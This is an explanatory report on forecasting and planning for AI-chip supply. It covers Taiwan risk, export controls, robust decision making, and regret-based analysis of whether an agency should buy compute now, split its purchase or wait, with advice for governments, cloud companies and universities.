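Two contrasting scenarios can't show that the policy causes the difference between them. Export rules can be strict or loose and the American lead can be large or small, but Anthropic describes only the two of these four combinations that support its argument. In the other two, strict rules might fail, perhaps because Chinese laboratories learn to manage without HBM, or loose rules might do little harm because Beijing limits purchases, as it did with the H200 in 2026. Anthropic also doesn't say how likely either scenario is, and neither includes a Taiwan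 crisis, which would cut off most of the new chips that the American lead depends on.

Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and rents a great deal of compute, so it could gain from weaker competitors and from fewer rival buyers for scarce chips. That is a good reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them, and several of its figures come from outside analysts. However, contrasting a good future with a bad one has a weakness as a planning tool. Wilkinson and Kupers point out that people have nothing to learn from the good future and don't want to explore the bad one.

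### How accurate are forecasts of chip supply?

Component models like Epoch AI's combine ranges for wafers, yield, packaging and memory into a range for total output. They work best over short periods, because small differences in growth compound. TSMC plans to expand 2 nm capacity by 70% a year. If a modeller allows for any rate from 50% to 90%, the highest result is 1.6 times the lowest after two years, more than three times after five years, and more than ten times after ten. A model's total can also be right by luck, as Grunewald's forecast of China's compute shows.

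One-off events, such as a new export rule or a blockade, are hard to model. Forecasters can estimate their probability directly if the question is precise enough to score, such as "Will Nvidia resume H200 sales to China by June 2027?" rather than "Will export controls succeed?"

Research gives more reason to trust human forecasters over short horizons than over long ones. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) scored tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 experts and found that most did worse than simple rules, such as assuming the latest trend would continue. In a later tournament funded by American intelligence agencies, teams that combined many people's estimates did much better, but most of the questions covered a year or less. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at judging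 which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at judging which borders would change, and the question of Taiwan's status in 2040 is more like the one about borders.

Forecasts also tend to fail at turning points, when people need them most. Wack gives the example of five prominent forecasters whose median prediction was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

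TSMC knows more about its customers' orders than any outsider, yet it underestimated its sales growth for 2026. In January it expected sales to grow by almost 30%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC forecasts 2026 sales to grow almost 30%, capex to expand* (2026). It raised the forecast in April, July and October, finally to 44%, which would put sales about 11% above the level implied in January.

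TSMC's forecast of the equipment it would need rose by 50% in the quarter after the end of 2025, and by July it was 90% above the end-of-2025 estimate. Cliff Hou, the company's deputy co-chief operating officer, gave these figures at an industry event in Taipei on 2 September, as 林 (2026) reports in *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* reports that TSMC's capital budget for 2026 rose by only about 15%. The forecast and the budget are compatible, since machines differ greatly in price and TSMC may not pay for all of them in 2026. Accounts of the talk differ on how many plants TSMC was building. 林 reports nearly 20, while Taipei Times (2026) gives 25.

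Customers may have asked for more than they will need, so the July figure could be too high and the first equipment forecast could still be the more accurate one. Either way, a planner should allow for forecasts of equipment needs being off by about a factor of two within a year.

Adding events to a forecast makes it less likely to come true, but people rarely notice. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. Their estimate was about three times as high, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A scenario in which trade talks collapse, China blockades Taiwan, the fabs stop, lenders panic and AI companies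 fail may feel convincing because each step explains the next. But if each of the five steps has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 17% chance.

### What a Taiwan wargame can add

In a wargame, people playing governments, armed forces or companies choose their moves, and umpires use rules to work out what follows. CSIS's 26 games of a Taiwan blockade are the best example for chip supply. Natural gas usually ran out within 10 days in these games, but that result depends largely on how much gas Taiwan stores, so a planner could get a similar answer from a spreadsheet.

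Games are more useful for studying choices that spreadsheets can't predict, such as whether Washington would escort merchant ships and whether Taiwan would give its remaining electricity to hospitals or to fabs. A game about AI compute could add players for Nvidia, the cloud companies and shipping insurers, and might show that each was counting on the same emergency capacity at Samsung.

A wargame can show that a certain response is possible and that a plan doesn't account for it, which often justifies changing the plan. But the results aren't probabilities. If China backed down in 20 of 26 games, that wouldn't mean it had a 77% chance of doing so in reality, because the designers chose the starting positions and the players aren't Chinese leaders.

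### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making (RDM) grew out of arguments at RAND, an American research organisation, about what computer models are for. In 1982, while the British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the organisation's combat modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models gave insight rather than predictions. RDM needs no such prediction, because it starts with a plan and searches for futures in which that plan fails.

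RAND developed the method for "deep uncertainty". *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines this as a situation where people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely different futures are, or how to value the outcomes. Chip supply meets at least the first two conditions. Suppose a government pays for plants abroad so that at least 20% of AI-chip output would survive the loss of Taiwan in 2030.

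**Frame the decision.** The people involved list four kinds of information, which RAND calls XLRM.

| Letter | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties the planner can't control | Growth in world output, delays at new plants |
| L | Levers the planner can use | Subsidies for fabs or packaging, stores of unpackaged dies |
| R | Relationships that link actions to results | Surviving output is limited by logic or packaging, whichever is scarcer |
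| M | Measures of success | The share of output that survives, and the public cost |

One method uses a computer to test the plan against hundreds or even millions of combinations of the uncertainties. Planners don't need to know how likely each combination is.

**Planners look for what the failures have in common.** Under the earlier assumptions, plants outside Taiwan could package 75,000 wafers a month in 2030 if they opened on time. That is at least 20% of the world total as long as the total doesn't exceed 375,000. If Taiwan expands so quickly that the total passes that figure, the plan fails even if every plant outside Taiwan opens on time. If those plants are two years late and can package only 20,000 wafers a month, the plan fails at any world total above 100,000, roughly the level of late 2026. A government that watched only for construction delays would miss the risk from fast growth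 in Taiwan.

Analysts often compare a plan with alternatives by measuring its regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that future. A robust plan has fairly low regret across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

**Planners then revise the plan and test it again.** Robust plans are usually adaptive: they set out what to do now, what to watch and how to respond. The government could check each year whether world packaging capacity is likely to pass 375,000 wafers a month, and pay for another line if so. Since a large packaging plant takes about two years to build, the government would have to decide by about 2027 or early 2028.

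The best-documented example is a water agency in southern California. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) tested the agency's 25-year plan in 200 futures. They counted the plan as failing if it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate, which happened in about 120 futures. Only three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only when they occurred together: less rain, less of it reaching the groundwater, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. Checking the plan every five years and correcting it if necessary reduced the failures to about 30. Adding some early investment in recycling and stored water reduced them to 25.

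RDM can also show when a conclusion depends on a single assumption. Two American government agencies had calculated that federal terrorism insurance would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would otherwise pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues found that under almost any other assumption the insurance would save money. IFP's estimate of how much compute American exports would give China similarly depended on Chinese companies being free to buy.

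RDM doesn't show how likely a plan is to fail. Analysts choose the futures to cover the possibilities, not to reflect how likely they are, so a plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of failing. The analysis also can't account for risks left out of the model, such as an export rule that would ruin the plan. Building a good model can be expensive, and most evidence for RDM comes from people who developed it. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), RAND uses RDM in areas such as water, energy and coastal planning. The case for using it on chips therefore rests mostly on analogy, though the analogy is fairly close because reservoirs and fabs both take years to build and serve an uncertain demand.

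### Why two-by-two grids mislead

Many planners still choose two uncertainties and draw a grid of four futures. This method was never central to Shell's own work, but Wilkinson and Kupers say people associate it with the company because Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted it as a consultant.

A scenario grid for chip supply might have Taiwan calm or in crisis on one axis and American export rules loose or strict on the other. These drivers aren't independent, because the US government would probably tighten its rules in a crisis. Suppose a crisis has a 10% chance, and rules would stay loose in half of calm futures but in only one crisis out of 20. Each calm box then has a 45% chance, a crisis with strict rules has a 9.5% chance, and a crisis with loose rules has a 0.5% chance. The grid gives all four boxes the same space, so planners would spend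 a quarter of their time on the one with a 0.5% chance.

Leaving out the links between supply, demand and credit can be more harmful. A Taiwan crisis would cut off most new chips and frighten lenders. Demand could jump as companies hurried to secure compute, or collapse along with AI share prices. A company that planned to survive a chip shortage by borrowing to buy used servers might be unable to get either the loans or the servers.

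Component models have the same problem if they draw each input separately. Suppose logic, packaging and memory each have an 80% chance of reaching their planned output. If they are independent, all three succeed 51% of the time and all three fail less than 1% of the time. If one cause, such as whether peace holds in the Taiwan Strait, decides all three, they all succeed 80% of the time and all fail 20% of the time. Treating them as independent would then understate the chance of the planned outcome and miss most of the risk that all three fail.

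Adding more risks to a chart doesn't solve this. An alliance of European chip companies and governments uses a chance-and-risk matrix, which plots each risk or opportunity by its impact in euros and the resources needed to deal with it. In *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 76,207 risks and opportunities from the public documents of five companies. Trade restrictions were among the top risks for all five, partly because the scoring formula gives geopolitical risks the highest weight and adds more for links to past events such as export controls. One expert per company checked the rankings, and agreement on risks averaged only 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

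This kind of matrix is a useful checklist, especially for a company that has never looked beyond its direct suppliers. Salkić and colleagues record in their database which events trigger others. But the finished chart shows each risk as a separate point, so a reader can't see that one crisis might cause several at once.

The California water plan failed only when three conditions coincided, so a two-by-two grid that varied any two of them and held the third at its normal level would have shown the plan succeeding in all four boxes. A better approach for chips is to start with an event, trace its effects on supply, rules, demand and finance, and change all four together in the model. Planners should also vary the assumed strength of these links, because nobody knows how lenders or officials would react.

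### One year, three to five years, and ten or more

For the next year, planners should rely mainly on a component model. Most of the fabs and packaging lines that will matter already exist, so planners can base the model on real quantities. Forecasters can add the odds of events such as a change in export rules. The ranges should still be wide because TSMC revised its own estimates so much in 2026. Anyone who depends on Taiwan should also have an emergency plan and test it in a wargame.

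RDM is best suited to planning three to five years ahead. At that range, a company or government can still change what it builds, and the component model is still good enough to show how a plan might fail. Nobody has reliable odds for a blockade or the next export rule that far ahead, but RDM can work with several sets of odds or none. A small organisation doesn't need RAND's software, because a spreadsheet with a few hundred combinations of growth, delays, rules and interest rates would find most of the weaknesses that matter. Planners can use wargames to explore how governments and competitors might react, then add those reactions to the spreadsheet as further futures.

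A single forecast of AI compute ten or more years ahead is nearly worthless, because modest disagreements about growth produce tenfold differences in the result. Narrative scenarios are the best starting point, provided that planners study the actors as carefully as Wack's team did and don't favour one scenario. Scenarios can include changes that no component model contains, such as Chinese EUV machines or AI that needs far less memory. Planners can then use RDM to test near-term decisions against a very wide range of these futures. Few decisions need a ten-year view of chip supply, since an AI chip bought in 2026 will be obsolete by 2036. The main exceptions are investments that last much longer than chips, such as fabs, power stations and training engineers.

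## How can a planner turn supply scenarios into a decision?

To compare strategies, a planner needs one model that covers every step from the factories to the computing jobs people can run. For example, a research agency in a country without a chip industry might have $7.5 million for AI compute in late 2026, enough for 100 B300s at the earlier price of $75,000 each, including the server. It could spend all the money immediately, spend half then and half in 2028, or wait until 2028.

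### A model in five steps

The agency should start by defining how much compute it needs, by when, at what price and with what right to use it. "More compute" is too vague to test a plan against. A better definition would be at least 60 B300-equivalents running by the end of 2028, for no more than $7.5 million, in a place where the agency's foreign researchers may legally use them. Anyone who plans to rent should also say which price they mean. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found in May 2026 that the largest clouds listed the same chip at three to six times the lowest prices of specialist providers.

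The planner next projects the world's stock of AI compute from the component limits. Suppose memory allows 11.7 million B300-sized chips in 2026, as in the earlier example, and packaging is the limit after that, at 150,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 200,000 in 2028. At 14.4 chips per wafer, factories make about 26 million chips in 2027 and 35 million in 2028. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the three years of production plus the 20 million H100e that designers had sold by the end of 2025 come to about 200 million H100e by the end of 2028. Extending growth of 2.3-fold a year would instead give 243 million. The component estimate is probably a bit low, since chips newer than the B300 will do more arithmetic per package.

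The planner then subtracts disruptions. If Taiwan ships nothing in 2028 and plants elsewhere keep producing a tenth of world output, the world loses 78 million H100e. The stock ends the year at about 122 million, 39% below plan.

The fourth step divides what is left by contract, price and law. Most of it is out of the agency's reach, because the owners use it themselves or have promised it to long-term tenants. The agency has to bid for the rest, and a rough estimate of the price is

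price = planned price × (1 − shortfall)^(−1/ε)

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their demand when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the planned price for 2028 was 0.7 times today's. With a 39% shortfall, the price becomes 1.1 times today's if ε is 1, 1.9 times if it is a half, and about three times if it is a third. New chips could cost even more than this, because their supply would have fallen by 90%.

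The law can prevent an agency from buying chips at any price. For example, a Malaysian agency that couldn't get an American licence to buy B300s would have to rent them.

Finally, the planner converts chips into usable compute:

usable compute = min(*B*/*p*, *A*, *L*) × *c* × *u*

*B* is the budget, *p* the price per chip, *A* the number of chips that sellers are willing to allocate to this buyer, and *L* the number it may legally have. Each chip has a peak performance of *c*, and *u* is the average share of that peak that the agency's own jobs reach over the year, counting idle hours as zero. This share can matter more than all the other factors. Epoch AI notes that the choice of inference software can change performance on identical hardware more than tenfold. At 50% of their peak, 60 chips would do as much of the agency's work as 100 chips at 30%.

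### Measured inputs and guesses

| Input | Quality | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | Good | TSMC reports revenue by process, though not the price per wafer |
| HBM, yearly total | Good | Micron and Goldman Sachs put the 2025 market at $35 billion and $36 billion |
| Packaging capacity | Fair | Analysts' estimates for the end of each year |
| Yields | Poor | A range of 50–85% for dies on advanced processes |
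| Finished chips not yet sold | Poor | Inferences from company-wide inventories |
| Share of compute open to new buyers | Guess | Most contracts are private |
| Elasticity of demand | Guess | Short and unusual price history |
| Odds and length of a Taiwan interruption | Guess | No comparable event |
| Export rules in 2028 | Guess | Frequent reversals since 2022 |
| Performance on the agency's own jobs | Measurable | A trial on a few rented chips |

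Analysts' estimates of packaging use agree fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, while JP Morgan estimates 192,000. Their estimates for Google's chips in 2025 differ more, at 81,000 and 96,000 respectively, possibly because JP Morgan counts all of Broadcom's orders. Inventories are much harder to estimate. AMD doesn't say how much of its inventory is AI chips, so Epoch AI allows for anything from 15% to 70%.

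Yearly totals are also safer to plan with than quarterly ones. An error of a few weeks in the assumed production time can move a large amount of memory from one quarter to the next, but it changes the yearly total less.

In this model, the guesses matter far more than errors in the measured inputs. If the packaging figures for 2027 and 2028 are 10% too high, the projected stock is about 8% too high. Changing the elasticity from 1 to 1/3 nearly triples the price after a Taiwan interruption. The agency would therefore learn little from a better wafer count and should instead test its plans against a wide range of prices.

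### Buy now, split the money or wait

The table shows how many B300-equivalents the agency ends up with in four futures. The prices are illustrative and are given as multiples of the late-2026 price.

| Future | Price in 2028 | Buy now | Split | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 0.7 | 100 | 121 | 143 |
| Memory shortage | 1.2 | 100 | 92 | 83 |
| Taiwan interruption | 3.0 | 100 | 67 | 33 |
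| Glut | 0.4 | 100 | 175 | 250 |

For example, an agency that splits its money in a glut buys 50 chips now and 50/0.4 = 125 in 2028.

The price for steady growth is cautious because it means a fall of about 16% a year, while the 30% a year mentioned earlier would bring the price down to 0.49. Recent history gives some support to the price for the memory shortage. In the November edition of Sarı's index, the median posted rent for chips released between 2020 and 2023, including the H100, rose 19%, from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. Rents may rise further, since TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecasts that HBM contract prices will rise to several times their level in 2027. If they tripled, the B300 server in the earlier example would cost 13% more if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, or 71% more if it kept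 its percentage markup. Better chips would offset some of this increase by 2028.

The next table gives each strategy's regret in chips, with its share of the best result in brackets.

| Future | Regret if it buys now | Regret if it splits | Regret if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 43 (30%) | 21 (15%) | 0 |
| Memory shortage | 0 | 8 (8%) | 17 (17%) |
| Taiwan interruption | 0 | 33 (33%) | 67 (67%) |
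| Glut | 150 (60%) | 75 (30%) | 0 |
| Largest regret | 150 (60%) | 75 (33%) | 67 (67%) |

Each of the three choices is best by a different criterion. An agency that wants the smallest regret in chips should wait, because 67 is less than 75 or 150. If it measures regret as a share of the best result, it should split the money, because 33% is less than 60% or 67%. If it only cares about the worst outcome, it should buy now and be sure of 100 chips.

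The two ways of measuring regret disagree because the numbers of chips are so much larger in a glut. Measured in chips, missing 150 in a glut counts for more than losing 67 in an interruption, even though the agency still has 100 chips in the glut and only 33 in the interruption. Measuring in chips makes sense if the agency's 200th chip would be as useful as its 20th, which is rarely true.

A minimum need is often easier to defend. If the agency needs 60 chips to keep its essential projects going, waiting is too risky because an interruption would leave it with 33. Splitting would leave it with 67, just enough to meet the need.

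An agency willing to use probabilities can compare averages instead. If the three futures without an interruption are equally likely, waiting yields an average of 159 chips without an interruption and 33 with one. Waiting then beats buying now as long as the chance of an interruption is below about 47%, which is much higher than most analysts would estimate. But this threshold depends heavily on the possibility of a glut. It falls to 16% if the agency rules out a glut and considers steady growth and a memory shortage equally likely.

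Splitting never has the best average, because in every future its yield is halfway between those of buying now and waiting. It can still be the right choice for an agency that needs 60 chips. If waiting is ruled out, splitting beats buying now on average up to the same 47%.

Waiting's narrow lead on regret in chips also depends on the price in a glut. If that price were 0.45 instead of 0.4, splitting would have the smallest regret. The agency doesn't have to divide its money in half, either. Spending 31% now gives the smallest regret in chips (46), and spending 53% now gives the smallest regret as a share (32%). To be sure of 60 chips, it has to spend at least 40% now. The criteria lead to completely different choices among the three original options, but to much more similar ways of dividing the money.

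### Earlier use, ageing, resale and exit clauses

The example counts chips owned in 2028 and ignores the work done before then by chips bought now. Suppose the agency instead counts chip-years until the end of 2031, and chips bought in 2028 start running at the end of that year. Buying now yields 500 chip-years. Waiting yields 429 with steady growth, 250 in a memory shortage, 100 after an interruption and 750 in a glut. Splitting the purchase has the smallest worst-case regret in chip-years (200, against 250 for buying now and 400 for waiting). Buying now has the smallest worst-case regret as a share of the best option's yield (33%, against 40% for splitting and 80% for waiting). Under each criterion, the preferred option has moved one step towards buying early. This count somewhat understates the value of waiting, because chips bought in 2028 would still have useful years left after 2031.

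Ageing, however, weakens the case for buying early. If 5% of chips fail each year, only 45 of 50 bought now will still work by 2028, and splitting the purchase leaves 62 after an interruption, barely above the minimum. Chips also lose value as better ones arrive, at a rate that is hard to predict. In Sarı's index, rents for chips from before 2020 fell by 40% in two years, while rents for the H100's group rose.

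Resale helps in the scenarios where buying now already does well. After an interruption, the agency could sell 40 of its 100 chips and recover 60% of its original budget, even at half of what new chips would then cost. In a glut, used chips would fetch very little, so resale would barely reduce the largest regret from buying now.

A flexible contract could improve on all three options. Suppose a seller offers the agency the right to buy chips in 2028 at today's price. If the seller thinks an interruption has a 5% chance and the other futures are equally likely, it has to charge about 14% of the agency's budget to break even. The agency could then buy 86 chips in a shortage or interruption, 123 with steady growth and 215 in a glut. Its largest regret would be 35 chips, or 14% of the best result.

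The contract's weak point is delivery, because many contracts excuse a seller from delivering during a war, when the agency would need the chips most. A lease on chips already running outside Taiwan is safer, preferably with a clause that lets the agency end it in 2028 if prices have fallen. The agency should check that the seller can't also end the lease early, because a seller with that right would use it in a shortage.

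Financial contracts may eventually offer another hedge. CME Group (2026), an American exchange operator, planned to launch futures on the rents of H100 and B200 chips on 5 October 2026, with each contract worth a month's rent of one chip. An agency that waited could buy these futures and be paid if rents rose. But The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator, would not approve them in time. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reported that at the end of October the CFTC was still deciding how to treat such contracts.

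Even if approved, the futures would be an inexact hedge. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) explains that rents vary by chip, location and contract, so the index may move differently from a particular customer's rent. The futures would also pay out in cash, which would be of limited use if nobody had chips to rent.

### Signs that should change the plan

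An agency that splits its money still has to decide when to spend the second half. It should set its thresholds in advance, because planners can easily explain away a bad number once they have seen it. The thresholds below are judgements, and another planner could reasonably choose different ones.

| Sign | Source | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract prices for ordinary memory | TrendForce, monthly | Up 30% in a quarter | Buy the second half early |
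| One-year H100 rents | SemiAnalysis, monthly | Up 20% in three months | Buy early, and sign any lease needed within a year |
| One-year B300 rents | SemiAnalysis, monthly | Below $3.21 an hour for three months | Delay purchases and renegotiate leases |
| Forward rents for 2028 | Silicon Data | Over 25% away from the model's assumption | Rerun the model |
| TSMC's capital budget for 2027 | TSMC's January earnings call | Below $60 billion | Expect less new supply from about 2029 |
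| Packaging plants outside Taiwan | Amkor and TSMC | Six months late | Assume less output survives an interruption |
| American export rules | Bureau of Industry and Security | A proposal covering the agency's country or users | Get legal advice and consider buying before it takes effect |
| Shipping around Taiwan | Carriers, insurers and Taiwan's government | China begins to stop merchant ships | Start the emergency plan |

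The $3.21 threshold is the rent at which a new server breaks even in the earlier example.

The first two signs would have worked reasonably well in the last shortage. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range for one-year H100 rents rose from about $1.73 in November 2025 to $2.08 in February 2026, just enough to cross the threshold, and rents rose another 16% by April. But on-demand H100s had already sold out in February, so anyone who needed chips immediately would have been too late. The warning from memory prices would have come earlier, since contract prices for ordinary memory rose by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. But this is only one episode, and it is easy to choose thresholds that fit a shortage in hindsight.

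Ordinary memory prices are a faster signal than HBM prices. Suppliers set HBM prices once a year, and TrendForce found that they lagged behind the market. HBM contracts are more useful for revising the assumed cost of chips in the following year. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* reports that talks on 2027 contracts began in the second quarter of 2026.

Forward rents can show whether the planner's assumptions are unusual. Silicon Data, which collects rental prices, introduced a curve of expected future rents in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* (杨) reports that the curve covers the H100, B200 and A100 for up to 36 months, so in late 2026 it reached past 2028. The curve shouldn't replace the four scenarios, because a single number can't show how bad an interruption would be and the forward rent for 2028 is mostly an opinion. Oil's future price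 is tied to its current price because traders can store oil when they expect the price to rise, but an unused hour of compute can't be stored.

For Taiwan, the agency needs to secure its minimum of 60 chips before China begins stopping ships, rather than wait for that sign. Once it happened, every other buyer would see the same news and prices would probably jump within hours. The price indexes might also be slow to show the jump. To guard against bad data, SemiAnalysis's composite index rejects implausibly large moves and can carry a provider's last accepted price forward for a while.

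Export rules can also set off a rush of buying before they take effect, as in December 2024, when Chinese companies stockpiled HBM. Epoch AI estimates that buyers other than the four large American designers accounted for about 36% of the HBM market that quarter and 15% the next. If an agency waits for the final text of a rule, others may already have bought what it needs.

The agency should check prices monthly and update the component model after each of TSMC's quarterly earnings calls. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) also lists new memory forecasts about once a quarter. Fully reviewing the futures and the choice between strategies every six months is probably enough, unless a sign crosses its threshold. Risk rankings based on company reports, such as the one by Salkić and colleagues, suit a yearly review. Their formula reduces a risk's weight by only about 10% for each year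 since a report last mentioned it, so the ranking changes much too slowly to guide buying decisions.

Renters need to check prices more often than buyers. The investor Tunguz reports that B200 rents on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. A quarterly review could have missed the whole rise. Tunguz also notes that rents tended to jump when major AI models came out, so a renter might want to sign before an expected release.

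By early December, renting a B200 cost $8.92 an hour on the same index, almost four times as much as in March, even though there had been no interruption in Taiwan. None of the four futures includes a boom in demand like this one. An agency that plans to rent should add such a boom as a fifth future, with prices at least three or four times today's.

### A government, a cloud company and a university

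A government usually needs a minimum amount of compute, such as enough for its hospitals, armed forces and researchers. It should secure that minimum first, in a place where another country can't easily cut it off. After that, it can do things the agency can't, such as pay for packaging plants, negotiate export licences, or require foreign data centres to reserve some capacity for local users. These measures take years, so it has to start well before it needs the compute.

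Governments also have to consider how their own purchases affect the price. The European Union's five planned gigafactories would need about 500,000 chips. If these were all B300s, they would be around 4% of the 11.7 million in the 2026 example. If supply were fixed and ε were a third, buying them in one year would raise the price for other buyers by about 14%. Spreading the purchase over several years would reduce this effect and protect governments from buying everything at the peak.

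A cloud company cares about profit, so the scenarios affect it almost in reverse. A shortage makes its chips more valuable, while a glut can bankrupt it. In the earlier example, a B300 costs its owner about $22,500 a year. If rents fell to $2 an hour, the chip would bring in about $14,000 a year, a loss of $8,500. At $8 an hour, it would make a profit of almost $34,000. The average of the two is a profit of about $12,500 per chip, but a company with 10,000 such chips, no long contracts and $100 million in cash could survive only about 14 months of the glut.

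The cloud company should therefore limit the number of chips it buys without a tenant to what it could afford to carry through a glut. It should buy more only when customers have signed contracts to rent them, even if it expects rents to rise. It could also sell rent futures if regulators approve them. AI developers could buy these futures because, as EconoTimes points out, they lose money when rents rise, while operators and their lenders lose money when rents fall.

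For a university, funding rules may matter more than chip prices, because grants often have to be spent by a fixed date. If half the budget would lapse before 2028, waiting yields 71 chips with steady growth, 42 in a memory shortage and 125 in a glut. The average is 79, so buying now is better even with no chance of an interruption. Doctoral students also can't wait two years for cheaper chips.

Few universities can keep 100 chips busy all year, and idle chips make each useful hour more expensive. A university would usually do better to buy or share a small cluster for steady work, apply for time on public machines, and rent for short peaks. Rents can rise suddenly, so the university should decide in advance which experiments it would postpone if they doubled.
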